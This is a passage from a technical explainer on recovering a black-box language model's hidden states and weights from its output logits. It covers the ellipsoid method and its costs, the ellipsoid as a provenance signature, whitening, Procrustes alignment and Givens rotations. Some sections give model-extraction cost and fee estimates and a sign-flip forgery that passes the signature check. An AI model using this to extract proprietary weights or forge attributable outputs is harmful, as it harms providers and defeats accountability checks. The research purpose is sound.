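Khilar measured the effect of noise in the logits on an artificial model of width 64. Without noise, the method recovered W up to a rotation with an RMS error of 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. Allowing any invertible matrix, which has 4,096 free parameters compared with 2,016 for a rotation, did not reduce the error, so the ellipsoid had determined everything except the rotation. With noise, the error grew in proportion to the noise level, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ at 0.0001 to 0.036 at 1. Even at a level of 1, where the noise was as large as the logits, the estimated width was still exactly 64. A provider that adds noise to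 its outputs would therefore make the recovered weights less accurate at levels far too low to hide the model's width.

### The cost

The difficulty with large models is the number of unknowns. Solving N linear equations in N unknowns by elimination takes about ⅔N³ operations and requires storing N² coefficients. N is about d²/2 here, so the time grows with the sixth power of the width and the memory with the fourth. At eight bytes per coefficient, this gives

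| Width | Unknowns in A | Memory for the equations | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 295,296 | 0.7 terabytes | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 4,096 | 8,390,656 | 560 terabytes | 3.9 × 10²⁰ |

This is why Carlini and colleagues recovered the output matrices only up to an invertible matrix in their main experiments, which used models with widths above 750.

Finlayson and colleagues timed an ellipsoid-fitting program on 64 processors for widths d from 8 to 256. They fitted a sixth-degree polynomial to the times and extended it to larger widths. The estimated time for a typical model with 70 billion parameters was thousands of years. They warn that such extrapolations are only meant to give an intuition. This one extends far beyond the measurements, since d⁶ grows about a billionfold between width 256 and width 8,192.

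The estimate also depends on the hardware. A machine that did 10¹⁵ operations a second could finish the arithmetic for width 4,096 in about four and a half days, if it could hold the 560 terabytes of coefficients. Such a machine is far beyond the reach of an ordinary user, but not obviously beyond that of a government or a large company. Finlayson and colleagues tried to reduce the work, but large models needed too much memory for graphics processors, and approximate methods ruined the accuracy. Faster matrix multiplication could help with the linear version, but the time would still grow at least as fast as the fourth power of the width.

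Collecting the outputs is expensive too. The observer needs about d²/2 prompts. If each query returns only a few log-probabilities, every prompt takes a number of queries proportional to d, because the observer must see about d tokens before calculating the rest. The prompts must also get longer as their number grows, since there are only so many one-token prompts. Finlayson and colleagues estimated the fees from OpenAI's prices on 16 September 2025:

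| Model | Width | Prompts needed | Estimated fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 512 | 131,327 | – |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4,650 (upper estimate) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 (at GPT-4 Turbo prices) |

If the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo is 4,096, as guessed in the 2024 study of its outputs, the fees would be about a third lower. They would still be far above the $2,000 that Carlini and colleagues gave in 2024 as an upper estimate for recovering the same model's output matrix up to an invertible matrix. The prices come from different years, but the gap exists mainly because recovery up to a rotation requires about d²/2 prompts, compared with about d for recovery up to an invertible matrix.

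Limited access to log-probabilities is a further obstacle. When Finlayson and colleagues wrote, OpenAI was the only major commercial provider that still offered them, and only for a few models and through workarounds.

### The ellipsoid as a signature

Because the ellipsoid is so hard to find, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that it can serve as a signature identifying which model produced an output. Each model has its own ellipsoid, and every complete set of log-probabilities that the model returns lies on it. This also holds for centred logits, because subtracting the mean is linear.

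Someone who knows W, the gain and the constant vector, if there is one, can check whether an output lies on the model's ellipsoid by reversing the last layer and testing whether the result has length one. The check requires the probabilities for only a single next token, and it doesn't require the prompt or the rest of the weights.

Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Olmo 2 7B, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 8B and GPT-oss. Outputs from different models usually lie in different d-dimensional subspaces, which would make them easy to tell apart. To remove this difference, the team moved each model's outputs into the subspace of each other model, changing the probabilities of shared tokens as little as possible. The model that had produced an output still gave the closest fit to the sphere, by several orders of magnitude. The test could even distinguish the final version of Olmo 2 from the last checkpoint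 saved before it.

An impostor can copy a model's subspace from about d outputs, but copying its ellipsoid takes about d²/2 outputs and the computation described above. Finlayson and colleagues therefore propose using the ellipsoid like the secret key in message authentication, which the sender and receiver share so that the receiver can confirm who wrote a message. A provider would give its model's ellipsoid to a trusted third party. If a user later claimed that the model had produced a harmful output and the provider denied it, the third party could check the output against the ellipsoid.

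The signature covers each set of log-probabilities separately, so a forger could collect genuine outputs and reorder them to support a text the model never wrote. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the third party could record every output, or use a program that reconstructs the preceding text from the probabilities and look for contradictions.

They also leave open whether someone could produce new points on the ellipsoid without first finding the ellipsoid. In their worst-case argument, about d² known points are needed to determine whether another point lies on the surface. But this argument allows the centre to be anywhere. With RMSNorm and no added constant, the centre is at the origin, so if x satisfies xᵀAx = 1, −x does too. Reversing the sign of every centred logit in one genuine output therefore gives a new point on the ellipsoid. This forgery passes the geometric check but has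 little practical use, since it makes the least likely token the most likely. In their 2026 paper on token rankings, Finlayson and colleagues say that the difficulty result covers only forging the model's parameters, and that the difficulty of forging outputs remains an open question.

Any change to the last layer changes the ellipsoid, so the signature is also easy to remove. A fixed temperature is less harmful because it multiplies all the logits by the same constant, which enlarges or shrinks the ellipsoid without changing its shape. An observer who fits the ellipsoid would include this constant in the estimate of W, and the angles between hidden states would stay correct.

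### Whitening

Whitening is a much easier way to reach coordinates that are unique up to a rotation. It transforms a set of vectors linearly so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one. The psychologists who required uncorrelated factors with variance one imposed the same condition.

Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the recovered points, and let B be the whitening matrix. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that B must satisfy BᵀB = Σ⁻¹. This equation has the same form as MᵀM = A, so if B is a solution, QB is also a solution for any orthogonal Q.

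Kessy and colleagues compare five common choices of B. The first is symmetric and keeps the new coordinates as close as possible to the original ones. The second orders the new coordinates by how much of the original variation they capture. The third uses the triangular matrix from a Cholesky decomposition. The last two apply the symmetric and ordered versions after scaling each original coordinate to variance one. All five are rotated or reflected versions of one another. For an outsider studying a language model, staying close to the original coordinates is no particular advantage, because those coordinates already include the effect of the unknown matrix K.

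Researchers also have some choice about which quantity to standardise. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) lists symmetric methods that use different reference matrices. One uses the covariance, which measures spread around the mean, and another uses the overlap matrix, which measures spread around zero. If the mean isn't zero, the two results differ by more than a rotation.

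The ellipsoid method rests on a fact about the model, but whitening imposes a condition that can change the angles between states.

In the two-dimensional example, whitening distorts lengths and angles that the ellipsoid method recovers. Suppose the model's states are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.6, 0.8) and their three opposites, so their mean is zero. Their covariance matrix C has rows (0.453, 0.16) and (0.16, 0.547). After whitening, the dot product of two states h and h′ is hᵀC⁻¹h′, whatever K was. The first two states then have lengths of 1.57 and 1.43, and the angle between them is about 109 degrees. In the model, both have length one and they are at right angles.

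Whitening gives a rotated copy of C^(−1/2)h, while the ellipsoid method gives a rotated copy of h itself. The two agree up to a constant factor only if the states vary equally in all directions.

Whitening needs only a covariance matrix, which the observer can begin to estimate from a little more than d prompts instead of millions. The singular value decomposition already nearly whitens the data, because the rows of Vᵀ are perpendicular and have equal length. Whitening is therefore a convenient starting point for methods that look for special axes in data, such as independent component analysis.

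But the distortion can be severe when a model barely uses some of its dimensions. At high precision, whitening would give GPT-2 Small's 11 weakly used dimensions the same variance as the others, so they would count just as much in every cosine.

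## How does orthogonal Procrustes alignment fix the rotation?

The ellipsoid method recovers every hidden state up to one unknown rotation or reflection. An observer who also had some of those states in the model's own coordinates could find this transformation by comparing the two versions. The usual method is orthogonal Procrustes alignment, which only rotates or reflects the vectors, without stretching them.

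The method comes from psychologists' work on rotating factors. In 1962, Hurley and Cattell looked for a rotation that would bring a set of factor loadings close to a hypothesised pattern. Peter Schönemann found the exact solution in his 1964 thesis and published it in *Psychometrika* in 1966.

### Schönemann's solution

Let X be an n by d matrix whose rows are the recovered vectors, and let Y hold the same n items in the reference coordinates. Each row of X and the matching row of Y form an anchor pair. Orthogonal Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of XR and Y. This R undoes the observer's unknown rotation.

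Since R preserves lengths, ‖XR‖² = ‖X‖², and expanding the square gives

‖XR − Y‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2 tr(RᵀXᵀY),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Only the last term depends on R, so the best R makes the trace as large as possible.

Take the singular value decomposition XᵀY = USVᵀ, with singular values s₁, …, s_d, and let Z = UᵀRV. Then

tr(RᵀXᵀY) = s₁Z₁₁ + s₂Z₂₂ + … + s_dZ_dd.

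Z is a product of orthogonal matrices, so it is orthogonal too. Its rows have length one, which means that no entry can exceed 1. The sum is therefore largest when every diagonal entry of Z is 1. Z is then the identity matrix, and

R = UVᵀ.

For example, let X have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2), and let Y have rows (0, 1) and (−2, 0). Then XᵀY has rows (0, 1) and (−4, 0), and its singular values are 4 and 1. The formula gives an R with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), which is a quarter turn. This R maps (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 2) to (−2, 0), so it matches both pairs exactly. The error formula also gives 5 + 5 − 2 × (4 + 1) = 0.

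The decomposition takes a small multiple of d³ operations, and d³ is about 7 × 10¹⁰ for width 4,096. Fitting the ellipsoid takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations, so an observer who has already done that has enough computing power for the alignment and only needs anchor pairs.

### Shifts, scale and reflections

If one set of vectors also has a constant vector added to it, no rotation about the origin can match the two sets. The remedy is to subtract the mean row from each set, find R from the centred rows, and then map a new vector x to

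(x − x̄)R + ȳ,

where x̄ and ȳ are the two means. Gürsoy, Haddad and Bothorel (2021), in *Alignment and stability of embeddings*, point out that the uncentred method can't find a shift, which matters to anyone who compares vectors by distance.

The means can also make a fit look better than it is. *Rotate2Think* (Sharma, Pal and Zouaq, 2026) took a language model's average state while reading a problem and used centred Procrustes alignment to predict its average state while reasoning about that problem. The predictions had a cosine above 0.96 with the true states. But the states in each set pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of about 0.93 to their mean, so predicting the mean reasoning state for every problem would have scored almost as well. Measuring the fit after subtracting the means avoids this.

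If the two sets differ in size by a constant factor, the best factor is (s₁ + … + s_d)/‖X‖². In the example it is 5/5 = 1. The scale doesn't affect R, because multiplying X by a positive number changes the singular values but not U or V. An observer who assumed that every hidden state has length one would need such a factor to match a reference with longer states.

UVᵀ can also be a reflection. If the second row of Y were (2, 0) instead of (−2, 0), R would have rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) and would exchange the two coordinates. When UVᵀ is a reflection, reversing the sign of the column of U that belongs to the smallest singular value gives the best pure rotation, but adds four times that singular value to the squared error. In this example the error rises from 0 to 4, because the rotation sends (1, 0) to (0, −1) instead of (0, 1).

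Chemists use this correction to superimpose molecules, since a molecule and its mirror image can be different substances. Applying it to hidden states recovered from outputs would be a mistake, because the unknown matrix may be a reflection.

### How many pairs determine R?

The solution is unique exactly when XᵀY has full rank d. If a singular value is zero, the matching diagonal entry of Z drops out of the sum, so it no longer has to be 1. Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Fair Fact-Checking* that when XᵀY has rank r, an orthogonal matrix of size d − r remains free. This matrix has (d − r)(d − r − 1)/2 free parameters, and every choice fits the anchor pairs equally well.

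Suppose the observer has one pair in the plane, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first row of R must be (0, 1), but the second can be (−1, 0), which makes R a rotation, or (1, 0), which makes it a reflection. In d dimensions, d − 1 independent pairs determine R except for this one sign, and d independent pairs determine it completely. Centring requires one more pair.

An arbitrary invertible matrix has about twice as many free parameters as an orthogonal one, but d independent pairs determine it too. Each pair gives d equations for an arbitrary matrix. For an orthogonal matrix, the first pair fixes only d − 1 parameters, the second d − 2, and so on, because the known lengths and angles make part of each new pair redundant. With perfect data, requiring R to be orthogonal therefore reduces the number of pairs needed by at most one. The requirement helps much more when the data are noisy or there are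 fewer than d pairs.

Researchers often have far fewer pairs. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fits a 768 by 768 orthogonal matrix between French and English word vectors from only 194 pairs, which leaves at least 164,451 of the matrix's 294,528 free numbers undetermined. Ahmad and colleagues fitted their matrices on 750 pairs, in models with widths from 3,072 to 8,192. For width 4,096 and rank 749, about 5.6 million of the 8.4 million free numbers remain undetermined.

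This does little harm if new states resemble the anchor states. Ahmad and colleagues found that, on average, at most 1.7% of a new state's squared length lay outside the directions covered by the anchor pairs. When they replaced the solution their software returned with the equally good solution closest to the identity matrix, in two models, the accuracy of the aligned model changed by less than 0.001.

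The matrices changed a lot. For Llama-3B, the average distance from the identity fell from 76.5 to 38.7, while a random rotation would be about 78.4 away. The software had also returned reflections for 12 of the 21 fitted layers, although a pure rotation would have fitted just as well each time. An underdetermined R can therefore move states accurately between coordinate systems even if most of its entries mean nothing. But finding out how a particular coordinate of the reference depends on the recovered coordinates would require enough pairs to cover every direction.

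### Noise and wrong pairs

When the pairs contain errors, no rotation matches them all, and UVᵀ gives the closest overall fit. Suppose an error changes the first row of Y in the example from (0, 1) to (0.3, 1). The best R then turns the plane by 86.6 degrees instead of 90. The error changes one entry of XᵀY by 0.3, and its two singular values add up to 5, so the rotation is off by about 0.3/5 = 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees.

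In more dimensions, the same ratio applies in the plane of any two singular directions. If both singular values are tiny, a little noise can rotate R by a large angle in that plane. An observer of GPT-2 Small would have this problem with its 11 weakly used dimensions.

A wrong pair, such as two words that aren't translations of each other, also makes R less accurate. If all the pairs are wrong, the method still returns an orthogonal matrix. Gürsoy and colleagues note that even two randomly generated sets of vectors yield a rotation, though a meaningless one.

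The fit to the anchor pairs may not reveal the problem. If the rows of X have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same is true of Y, some orthogonal matrix takes every row of X exactly to its partner, however the rows are paired. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles, so a few hundred unrelated pairs would fit almost perfectly. To check an alignment, the researcher has to set some pairs aside, fit R on the rest and measure the error on the pairs left out.

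### A rotation or any linear map?

An alternative is to drop the requirement that R be orthogonal and fit an unrestricted d × d matrix by least squares. This matrix has d² free parameters and always fits the anchor pairs at least as well as the best orthogonal matrix.

In the example with the error, the least-squares matrix fits the anchor pairs better than the rotation does, but it is less accurate on a new vector. The matrix has rows (0.3, 1) and (−1, 0) and fits both pairs exactly, including the error, while the rotation leaves a squared error of 0.07. The true quarter turn sends the new vector (3, 1) to (−1, 3). The rotation sends it to about (−0.82, 3.05), which is off by 0.19, and the least-squares matrix sends it to (−0.1, 3), which is off by 0.9.

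With fewer than d pairs, least squares also deletes information. In a three-dimensional example from Ahmad and colleagues, both anchor vectors have a third coordinate of zero. Standard methods return the least-squares matrix with the smallest entries, which sets the third coordinate of every new vector to zero. An orthogonal matrix preserves that coordinate's size, though the two pairs don't determine its sign.

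Ahmad and colleagues compared the two kinds of map inside language models. They asked eight models whether factual claims were true, in English and seven other languages, and found that the models judged the claims better in English. They then aligned a model's hidden states for a claim in another language with its states for the same claim in English. They did this at up to three middle layers, fitting the maps on 750 claims and testing them on another 750.

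Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. The averages outside English were

| Change to the hidden states | AUROC on new claims |
|---|---|
| None | 0.820 |
| Shift and orthogonal matrix | 0.853 |
| Unconstrained linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Shift and orthogonal matrix, fitted on scrambled pairs | 0.621 |

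The models did worse with the unconstrained map than when left alone. Deleting the part of each new state outside the anchor directions can't be the main reason, since that part was so small. Ahmad and colleagues blame the map's stretching and shrinking of the directions it does cover. The last row of the table also shows that the correct pairing matters, because scrambling changed only which claims were paired.

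An unconstrained map works better when there are many accurate pairs and the true relation isn't a rotation. For example, an observer who has factored the logits but not fitted the ellipsoid knows the states only up to an invertible matrix, so a rotation alone couldn't align them with the originals.

### Where could anchor pairs come from?

The observer of a black box knows which prompt produced each recovered state and which token belongs to each row of the recovered output matrix, so matching items is easy. But each anchor pair also needs the item's vector in the reference coordinates. If those are the model's own coordinates, the vector is on the provider's computers. The observer can't determine it from the outputs, which would be the same whichever rotation the model used, and so needs another source for the reference.

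An observer who recovers the states for the same prompts in January and again in June can align the two sets with each other, although both would still be in unknown coordinates relative to the model's own. The alignment removes any difference in coordinates between the two sets, and the remaining difference shows how far the provider has changed the model. Gürsoy and colleagues used this approach on networks that change over time, such as social networks, where a program assigns a vector to each member at each date. Aligning the vectors from different dates improved predictions about the network by up to 90%.

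In tests on open models, researchers have the true weights as a reference. Carlini and colleagues used these weights to find the unknown matrix and measure their recovery errors, as did Chen and Gong.

An outsider can get close to the same position if the provider made the black box by fine-tuning an open model, that is, by training its public weights further. The extra training starts in the open model's coordinates and, if it is brief, usually changes the weights only slightly. The open output matrix then supplies a reference vector for every token, which gives 32,000 anchor pairs for a model like LLaMA 7B, with width 4,096. If the provider left the output matrix unchanged, least squares gives all of G, and the observer doesn't need the ellipsoid.

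The three-token model illustrates how to test a guess about the open model. Suppose the observer has recovered the rows (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.4, −0.2), and the open model has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Aligning the first two tokens gives an R with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). This R maps the third recovered row to (1, 1), which is exactly the open model's third row. Only the third token tests the guess, because the first two would have matched any open model whose first two rows are perpendicular and have length one.

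If the provider changed the output matrix, the alignment is only approximate. If further training applied the same small rotation to every row, Procrustes alignment would treat it as part of the unknown rotation and remove it. The remaining difference is therefore the smallest change to the weights that fits the outputs, and the real change may have been larger.

Finally, the observer can use a different model as the reference, by running an open model on the same prompts and aligning the recovered states with that model's states. This translates the recovered states into the open model's coordinates. The observer might then be able to apply tools built for the open model, such as a classifier that predicts some property of the text from its states. But the observer can't infer anything about the black box's 17th coordinate from how the translated states vary along the open model's 17th coordinate.

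A rotation can translate one model's hidden states into another's only to the extent that the two models arrange their states similarly. Roeder and colleagues' theorem doesn't guarantee this for separately trained models, so how well a rotation works has to be tested experimentally.

### Translating words

The longest-running experiment of this kind aligns word embeddings across languages. A program trained on a large amount of text in one language gives each word a single vector, based on the words that tend to appear near it. The vectors for two languages have unrelated coordinates, so researchers align them using word pairs from a bilingual dictionary as anchors. They can then translate a new word by finding the nearest vector in the other language.

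Ruder, Cotterell and colleagues (2018), in *A Discriminative Latent-Variable Model for Bilingual Lexicon Induction*, compared several methods on vocabularies of 200,000 words. With 5,000 anchor pairs, the nearest vector was the correct translation for these percentages of test words:

| Map from one language to the other | English–Italian | English–German | English–Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any matrix | 34.9 | 35.0 | 25.9 |
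| Orthogonal matrix | 36.7 | 40.8 | 28.2 |
| Orthogonal matrix, vectors scaled to length one | 36.9 | 41.3 | 28.2 |
| The same, with centring | 39.3 | 41.9 | 30.6 |

The orthogonal matrix did better in all three language pairs, although it can't fit the anchor pairs as closely, and centring helped further. Even the best of these methods gave the wrong word more than half the time. Ruder and colleagues acknowledge evidence that the vectors of different languages don't really have the same shape, partly because many words have several meanings.

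With only 25 anchor pairs, all four methods scored below 0.25%. A later method, from 2017, starts from the same 25 pairs but repeatedly enlarges its own dictionary. It reached 37% for English and Italian.

### Translating hidden states

In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on the hidden states of language models. They used small models of the same design, each trained on text in only one of nine languages. For every pair of languages, they collected about 5,000 translated sentence pairs and ran each sentence through the model for its language. They averaged each sentence's token states into one vector, giving later tokens more weight. They fitted the maps on 80% of the sentence pairs and tested them on the rest.

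| Map between the final layers | Mean squared error on new sentences | Nearest state is the translation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.258 | 0.2% |
| Orthogonal matrix | 0.689 | 88.7% |
| Any matrix and a shift | 0.439 | 81.4% |
| Small neural network | 0.456 | 80.9% |

The orthogonal matrix gave the right translation most often, but its squared error was more than 50% higher than that of the unconstrained map. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the unconstrained map reduces the error by stretching some directions, which distorts the angles that determine which state is nearest. Part of the difference in error may come from a shift, which they allowed for the unconstrained map but not for the orthogonal one.

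Their conclusion that a rotation is nearly sufficient seems too strong for the states themselves. If the models' original coordinates are unrelated, predicting zero for every sentence would give roughly half of the first error, or about 1.13. The orthogonal matrix leaves about 61% of that error. It therefore reproduces enough of a state to pick out its translation from about 1,000 candidates, but doesn't come close to reproducing the full state.

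Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the receiving model could use the translated states. In a German prompt asking for the capital of one country, they replaced the state at the country's name with the rotated English state for another country. This made the second country's capital more probable in 85% of cases. The German model's own state for the second country did so in 98% of cases, and random vectors did so in about 50%. Across five languages, the rotated states succeeded in 66% to 85% of cases. This measure counts any increase in probability, so the model's answer may not have changed.

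Procrustes alignment can also align models of different widths. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists equal width as a requirement, but the formula UVᵀ also works when XᵀY is rectangular. It then matches the smaller space with part of the larger one.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used this version on language models from different developers. For each word, they calculated the direction in an inner layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce the word. They fitted the map on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others by adding the translated directions to the second model's states. The orthogonal map had 92% of the effect of the best unconstrained map.

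Murphy and Brostow had the weights of every model. An outsider can't calculate these inner directions from outputs, but can recover the directions at the last layer, which are the rows of the output matrix. Murphy and Brostow compared how 23 models from five families arrange 1,456 words, using a similarity score that is about 0 for unrelated arrangements and 1 for arrangements with the same pattern of angles. Between families, the average score was 0.64 for the output matrices and 0.78 for directions in the late inner layers.

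An outsider who knows the states only up to an invertible matrix also doesn't know the angles between them. *StateBridge* (2026), a method for passing hidden states between language models, whitens the first model's states before rotating them. If the two models' states were linearly related, whitening both sets would leave the outsider with only a rotation to find. The anchor pairs would then have to determine about half as many numbers, but whitening would distort the states.

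## When is the rotation written as a product of Givens rotations?

Procrustes alignment finds the best rotation with a single formula, but only if the observer has anchor pairs and measures the fit by squared error. Other goals usually have no such formula, so the observer has to search for the rotation. These goals include making the hidden states as sparse as possible, making their coordinates independent, maximising a likelihood, and matching two sets of states without knowing which belong together.

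Searching over orthogonal matrices is awkward because changing one entry almost always means the columns are no longer perpendicular unit vectors. One solution is to write the matrix as a product of Givens rotations, each of which turns two coordinates by one angle and leaves the others fixed. Every choice of angles then gives an orthogonal matrix, so a program can vary the angles freely.

### Reducing a rotation to the identity

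Wallace Givens introduced these rotations to numerical analysts in the 1950s. If a vector has the values a and b in positions i and j, the Givens rotation by the angle θ replaces them with

a cos θ − b sin θ and a sin θ + b cos θ.

Multiplying a matrix on the left by this rotation combines rows i and j in the same way. A suitable angle makes any chosen entry of row j zero.

Givens rotations can reduce a d × d rotation matrix R to the identity one column at a time. The first d − 1 rotations each combine the first row with one of the other rows, using the angle that makes the other row's entry in the first column zero. The first column still has length one, so it is now (1, 0, …, 0), and the first row must be the same. The remaining rows and columns form a smaller rotation matrix, which takes d − 2 rotations for its first column, and so on, for a total of d(d − 1)/2. Undoing the rotations in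 reverse order rebuilds R, so their angles describe it completely.

For example, let P be the matrix with rows (0, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which moves each coordinate down one place and the last one to the top. The reduction takes two quarter turns:

- In the plane of coordinates 1 and 2, a quarter turn replaces row 1 with row 2, and row 2 with minus row 1. The rows are now (1, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0).
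- The last entry of the first column is already zero, so the angle for coordinates 1 and 3 is zero.
- In the plane of coordinates 2 and 3, a quarter turn replaces row 2 with row 3, and row 3 with minus row 2. This gives the identity.

P is therefore the product of two quarter turns, and its three angles are 90, 0 and 90 degrees. It is also a single turn of 120 degrees about the axis through (1, 1, 1). P leaves the all-ones vector in place, as LayerNorm requires, but neither quarter turn does. To search only the rotations LayerNorm allows, an observer would first choose coordinates in which the all-ones direction is an axis, then apply Givens rotations to the other d − 1 coordinates.

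A reflection has determinant −1 and rotations have determinant +1, so writing a reflection as a product of Givens rotations requires one extra sign change. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) exchanges two coordinates. A quarter turn changes its rows to (1, 0) and (0, −1), but no further rotation can remove the minus sign. *A Block Coordinate Descent Method for Nonsmooth Composite Optimization under Orthogonality Constraints* (2023) handles both rotations and reflections by letting each step be either a rotation or a reflection of two coordinates.

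### Changing one angle at a time

Shalit and Chechik (2013), in *Efficient coordinate-descent for orthogonal matrices through Givens rotations*, turn this into a search method. Their program starts from some orthogonal matrix U and repeats three steps:

- Pick two coordinates i and j at random.
- Find the angle θ for which U times the Givens rotation by θ gives the objective its lowest value.
- Replace U with that product.

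Multiplying U on the right by a Givens rotation changes only two columns and takes 6d additions and multiplications, which is 24,576 for width d = 4,096. Restoring orthogonality after an arbitrary change to one entry can take on the order of d³ operations, or about 7 × 10¹⁰ at that width. Going through every pair of coordinates once takes about 3d³ operations. Finding the best angles takes additional computation that depends on the objective. In one application, it took between 5 and 10 evaluations of the objective per angle.

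That application was sparse principal component analysis, which looks for principal components that involve few of the original variables. On data from 102 prostate tissue samples, with 12,600 genes measured in each, the method's solution was sparser and explained more variance than that of an established method, and it took less computation. The orthogonal matrix was 102 by 102, so it had 5,151 angles.

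The three-token model needs only one angle. The earlier rotation gave its output matrix the rows (0.6, −0.8), (0.8, 0.6) and (1.4, −0.2). Suppose the objective is the sum of the absolute values of the entries, which tends to be small for sparse matrices. For this matrix, the sum is 4.4.

Turning the rows by about 53 degrees restores (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and lowers the sum to 4. But turning them by 8 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), (0.71, 0.71) and (1.41, 0), with a sum of 4.24, and any small turn from there increases the sum. A program that started at 4.4 and reduced the sum in small steps would stop at 4.24 and return the wrong rows.

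Frerix and Bruna (2019), in *Approximating Orthogonal Matrices with Effective Givens Factorization*, prove that at least one entry is zero at every local minimum of this sum over one angle. A program therefore only has to check the angles that place a row on an axis. In the example, the two such angles within a quarter turn are 8 and 53 degrees, and comparing the sum at each gives the right answer.

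With more coordinates, optimizing each angle in turn doesn't guarantee the best combination of angles. Shalit and Chechik prove that their method approaches points where no small rotation improves the objective to first order, and that among isolated points of this kind it is stable only at local minima. Frerix and Bruna conjecture that the sum of absolute values has local minima that are not global. A researcher would run the search from several starting matrices and keep the best result.

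### Angles in Bayesian inference

Some researchers want to know every rotation that is plausible given the data, and how plausible each one is. Bayesian programs answer such questions by drawing many samples from a probability distribution over the unknowns. Popular ones such as Stan require unknowns that can vary freely, so they had no built-in way to handle an orthogonal matrix. *General Bayesian Inference over the Stiefel Manifold via the Givens Representation* (Pourzanjani, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) replaced the matrix with its Givens angles, which required two corrections.

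The first is needed because equal ranges of angles cover unequal portions of the set of matrices. On a globe, a patch ten degrees of latitude by ten degrees of longitude covers much less area near a pole than at the equator, so choosing both angles uniformly would put too many points near the poles. The usual correction multiplies the probability density by the determinant of the table of derivatives. Here the table has a row for each matrix entry and a column for each angle, so it isn't square and has no determinant.

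Pourzanjani and colleagues instead measured how each column of the matrix moves in the directions perpendicular to itself and the columns before it. This gives a square table. Rotations that belong to later columns don't move earlier ones, so half of the table's blocks are zero and the determinant simplifies to a product with one factor for each pair i < j:

cos^(j−i−1) θᵢⱼ.

In three dimensions, the product is cos θ₁₃, so an angle of 60 degrees gets half the weight of an angle of zero. Similarly, a narrow band of latitude at 60 degrees on a globe has half the area of an equally wide band at the equator.

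At width 4,096, the factor for coordinates 1 and 4,096 is the cosine of their rotation angle raised to the power 4,094. In a uniformly random rotation, this angle is within about 0.9 degrees of zero two-thirds of the time. A search for the single best matrix should leave out the product of these factors, because including it would favour small angles regardless of the data.

The other correction deals with the ends of the angle range, which runs from −180 to 180 degrees for angles between neighbouring coordinates. Both ends represent the same rotation, but a sampling program treats them as far apart. In a test with 1,000 draws from a distribution centred where the two ends meet, Stan's sampler stayed on one side and missed half of the distribution.

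Pourzanjani and colleagues join the ends by representing each such angle as the direction of a point (x, y) in the plane. They keep the point's distance from the origin close to one so that its direction is well defined.

The remaining angles run from −90 to 90 degrees. The corrected density is zero at both ends, just as circles of latitude shrink to nothing at the poles of a globe, so the sampler can't reach matrices with these angles even if they are plausible. Pourzanjani and colleagues cut off a strip 0.00001 radians wide at each end. In the published version of the paper, *Bayesian Inference over the Stiefel Manifold via the Givens Representation* (2021), they drew 100,000 random 50 by 10 matrices to find out how much this excludes. The strips excluded none of them, though strips 0.1 radians wide would have excluded 5,266.

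In a model of which of 230 proteins interact, the Givens method took about 300 seconds to draw 1,000 samples. Geodesic Monte Carlo, which moves through the set of orthogonal matrices directly, took 812 seconds. The model used a 230 by 3 matrix, which the Givens method represents with 684 angles.

Successive samples tend to resemble each other, so statisticians estimate how many independent samples they are equivalent to. After 500 warm-up draws, the Givens method's samples of the model's constant term were equivalent to 496 independent ones, compared with 22 for Geodesic Monte Carlo. For the reported matrix entries, the figure was 500 for both methods. The comparison partly reflects differences in software, since Stan, which ran the Givens method, tunes itself, while the Geodesic Monte Carlo program used settings from an earlier study.

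In tests on uniformly random matrices, Geodesic Monte Carlo scaled better for tall, thin matrices and the Givens method for nearly square ones. An unknown rotation of hidden states is a square matrix, which favours the Givens method. But the largest matrix tested had 9,945 angles, and a rotation at width 4,096 has more than 800 times as many.

### Duplicate angles and the two halves

One matrix can have several sets of angles. The cyclic permutation P has the angles 90, 0 and 90 degrees, but −90, 180 and −90 degrees give the same matrix. Restricting the middle angle, θ₁₃, to the range from −90 to 90 degrees removes this duplicate, but others remain at the ends of that range. When θ₁₃ is 90 degrees, for instance, only the sum of the other two angles matters, so infinitely many settings give the same matrix. The angles also depend on the order of the planes. An individual angle therefore has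 no meaning on its own, and two searches should be compared by the matrices they return.

Square orthogonal matrices have determinant +1 or −1, and no gradual change of angles leads from one group to the other. A product of Givens rotations always has determinant +1, so it cannot represent a square matrix with determinant −1. When a matrix has fewer columns than rows, a half turn involving an unused row can remove a stray minus sign, so Givens angles can represent any such matrix with orthonormal columns. Pourzanjani and colleagues write in both versions of their paper that Givens angles can represent any orthogonal matrix, without excluding square matrices with determinant −1.

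The hidden states recovered from a language model may differ from the originals by a reflection, so an observer may need to search over rotations twice, reversing the sign of one coordinate the second time. One search is enough if the objective doesn't depend on the signs of the coordinates, as with a sum of absolute values.

### Millions of angles

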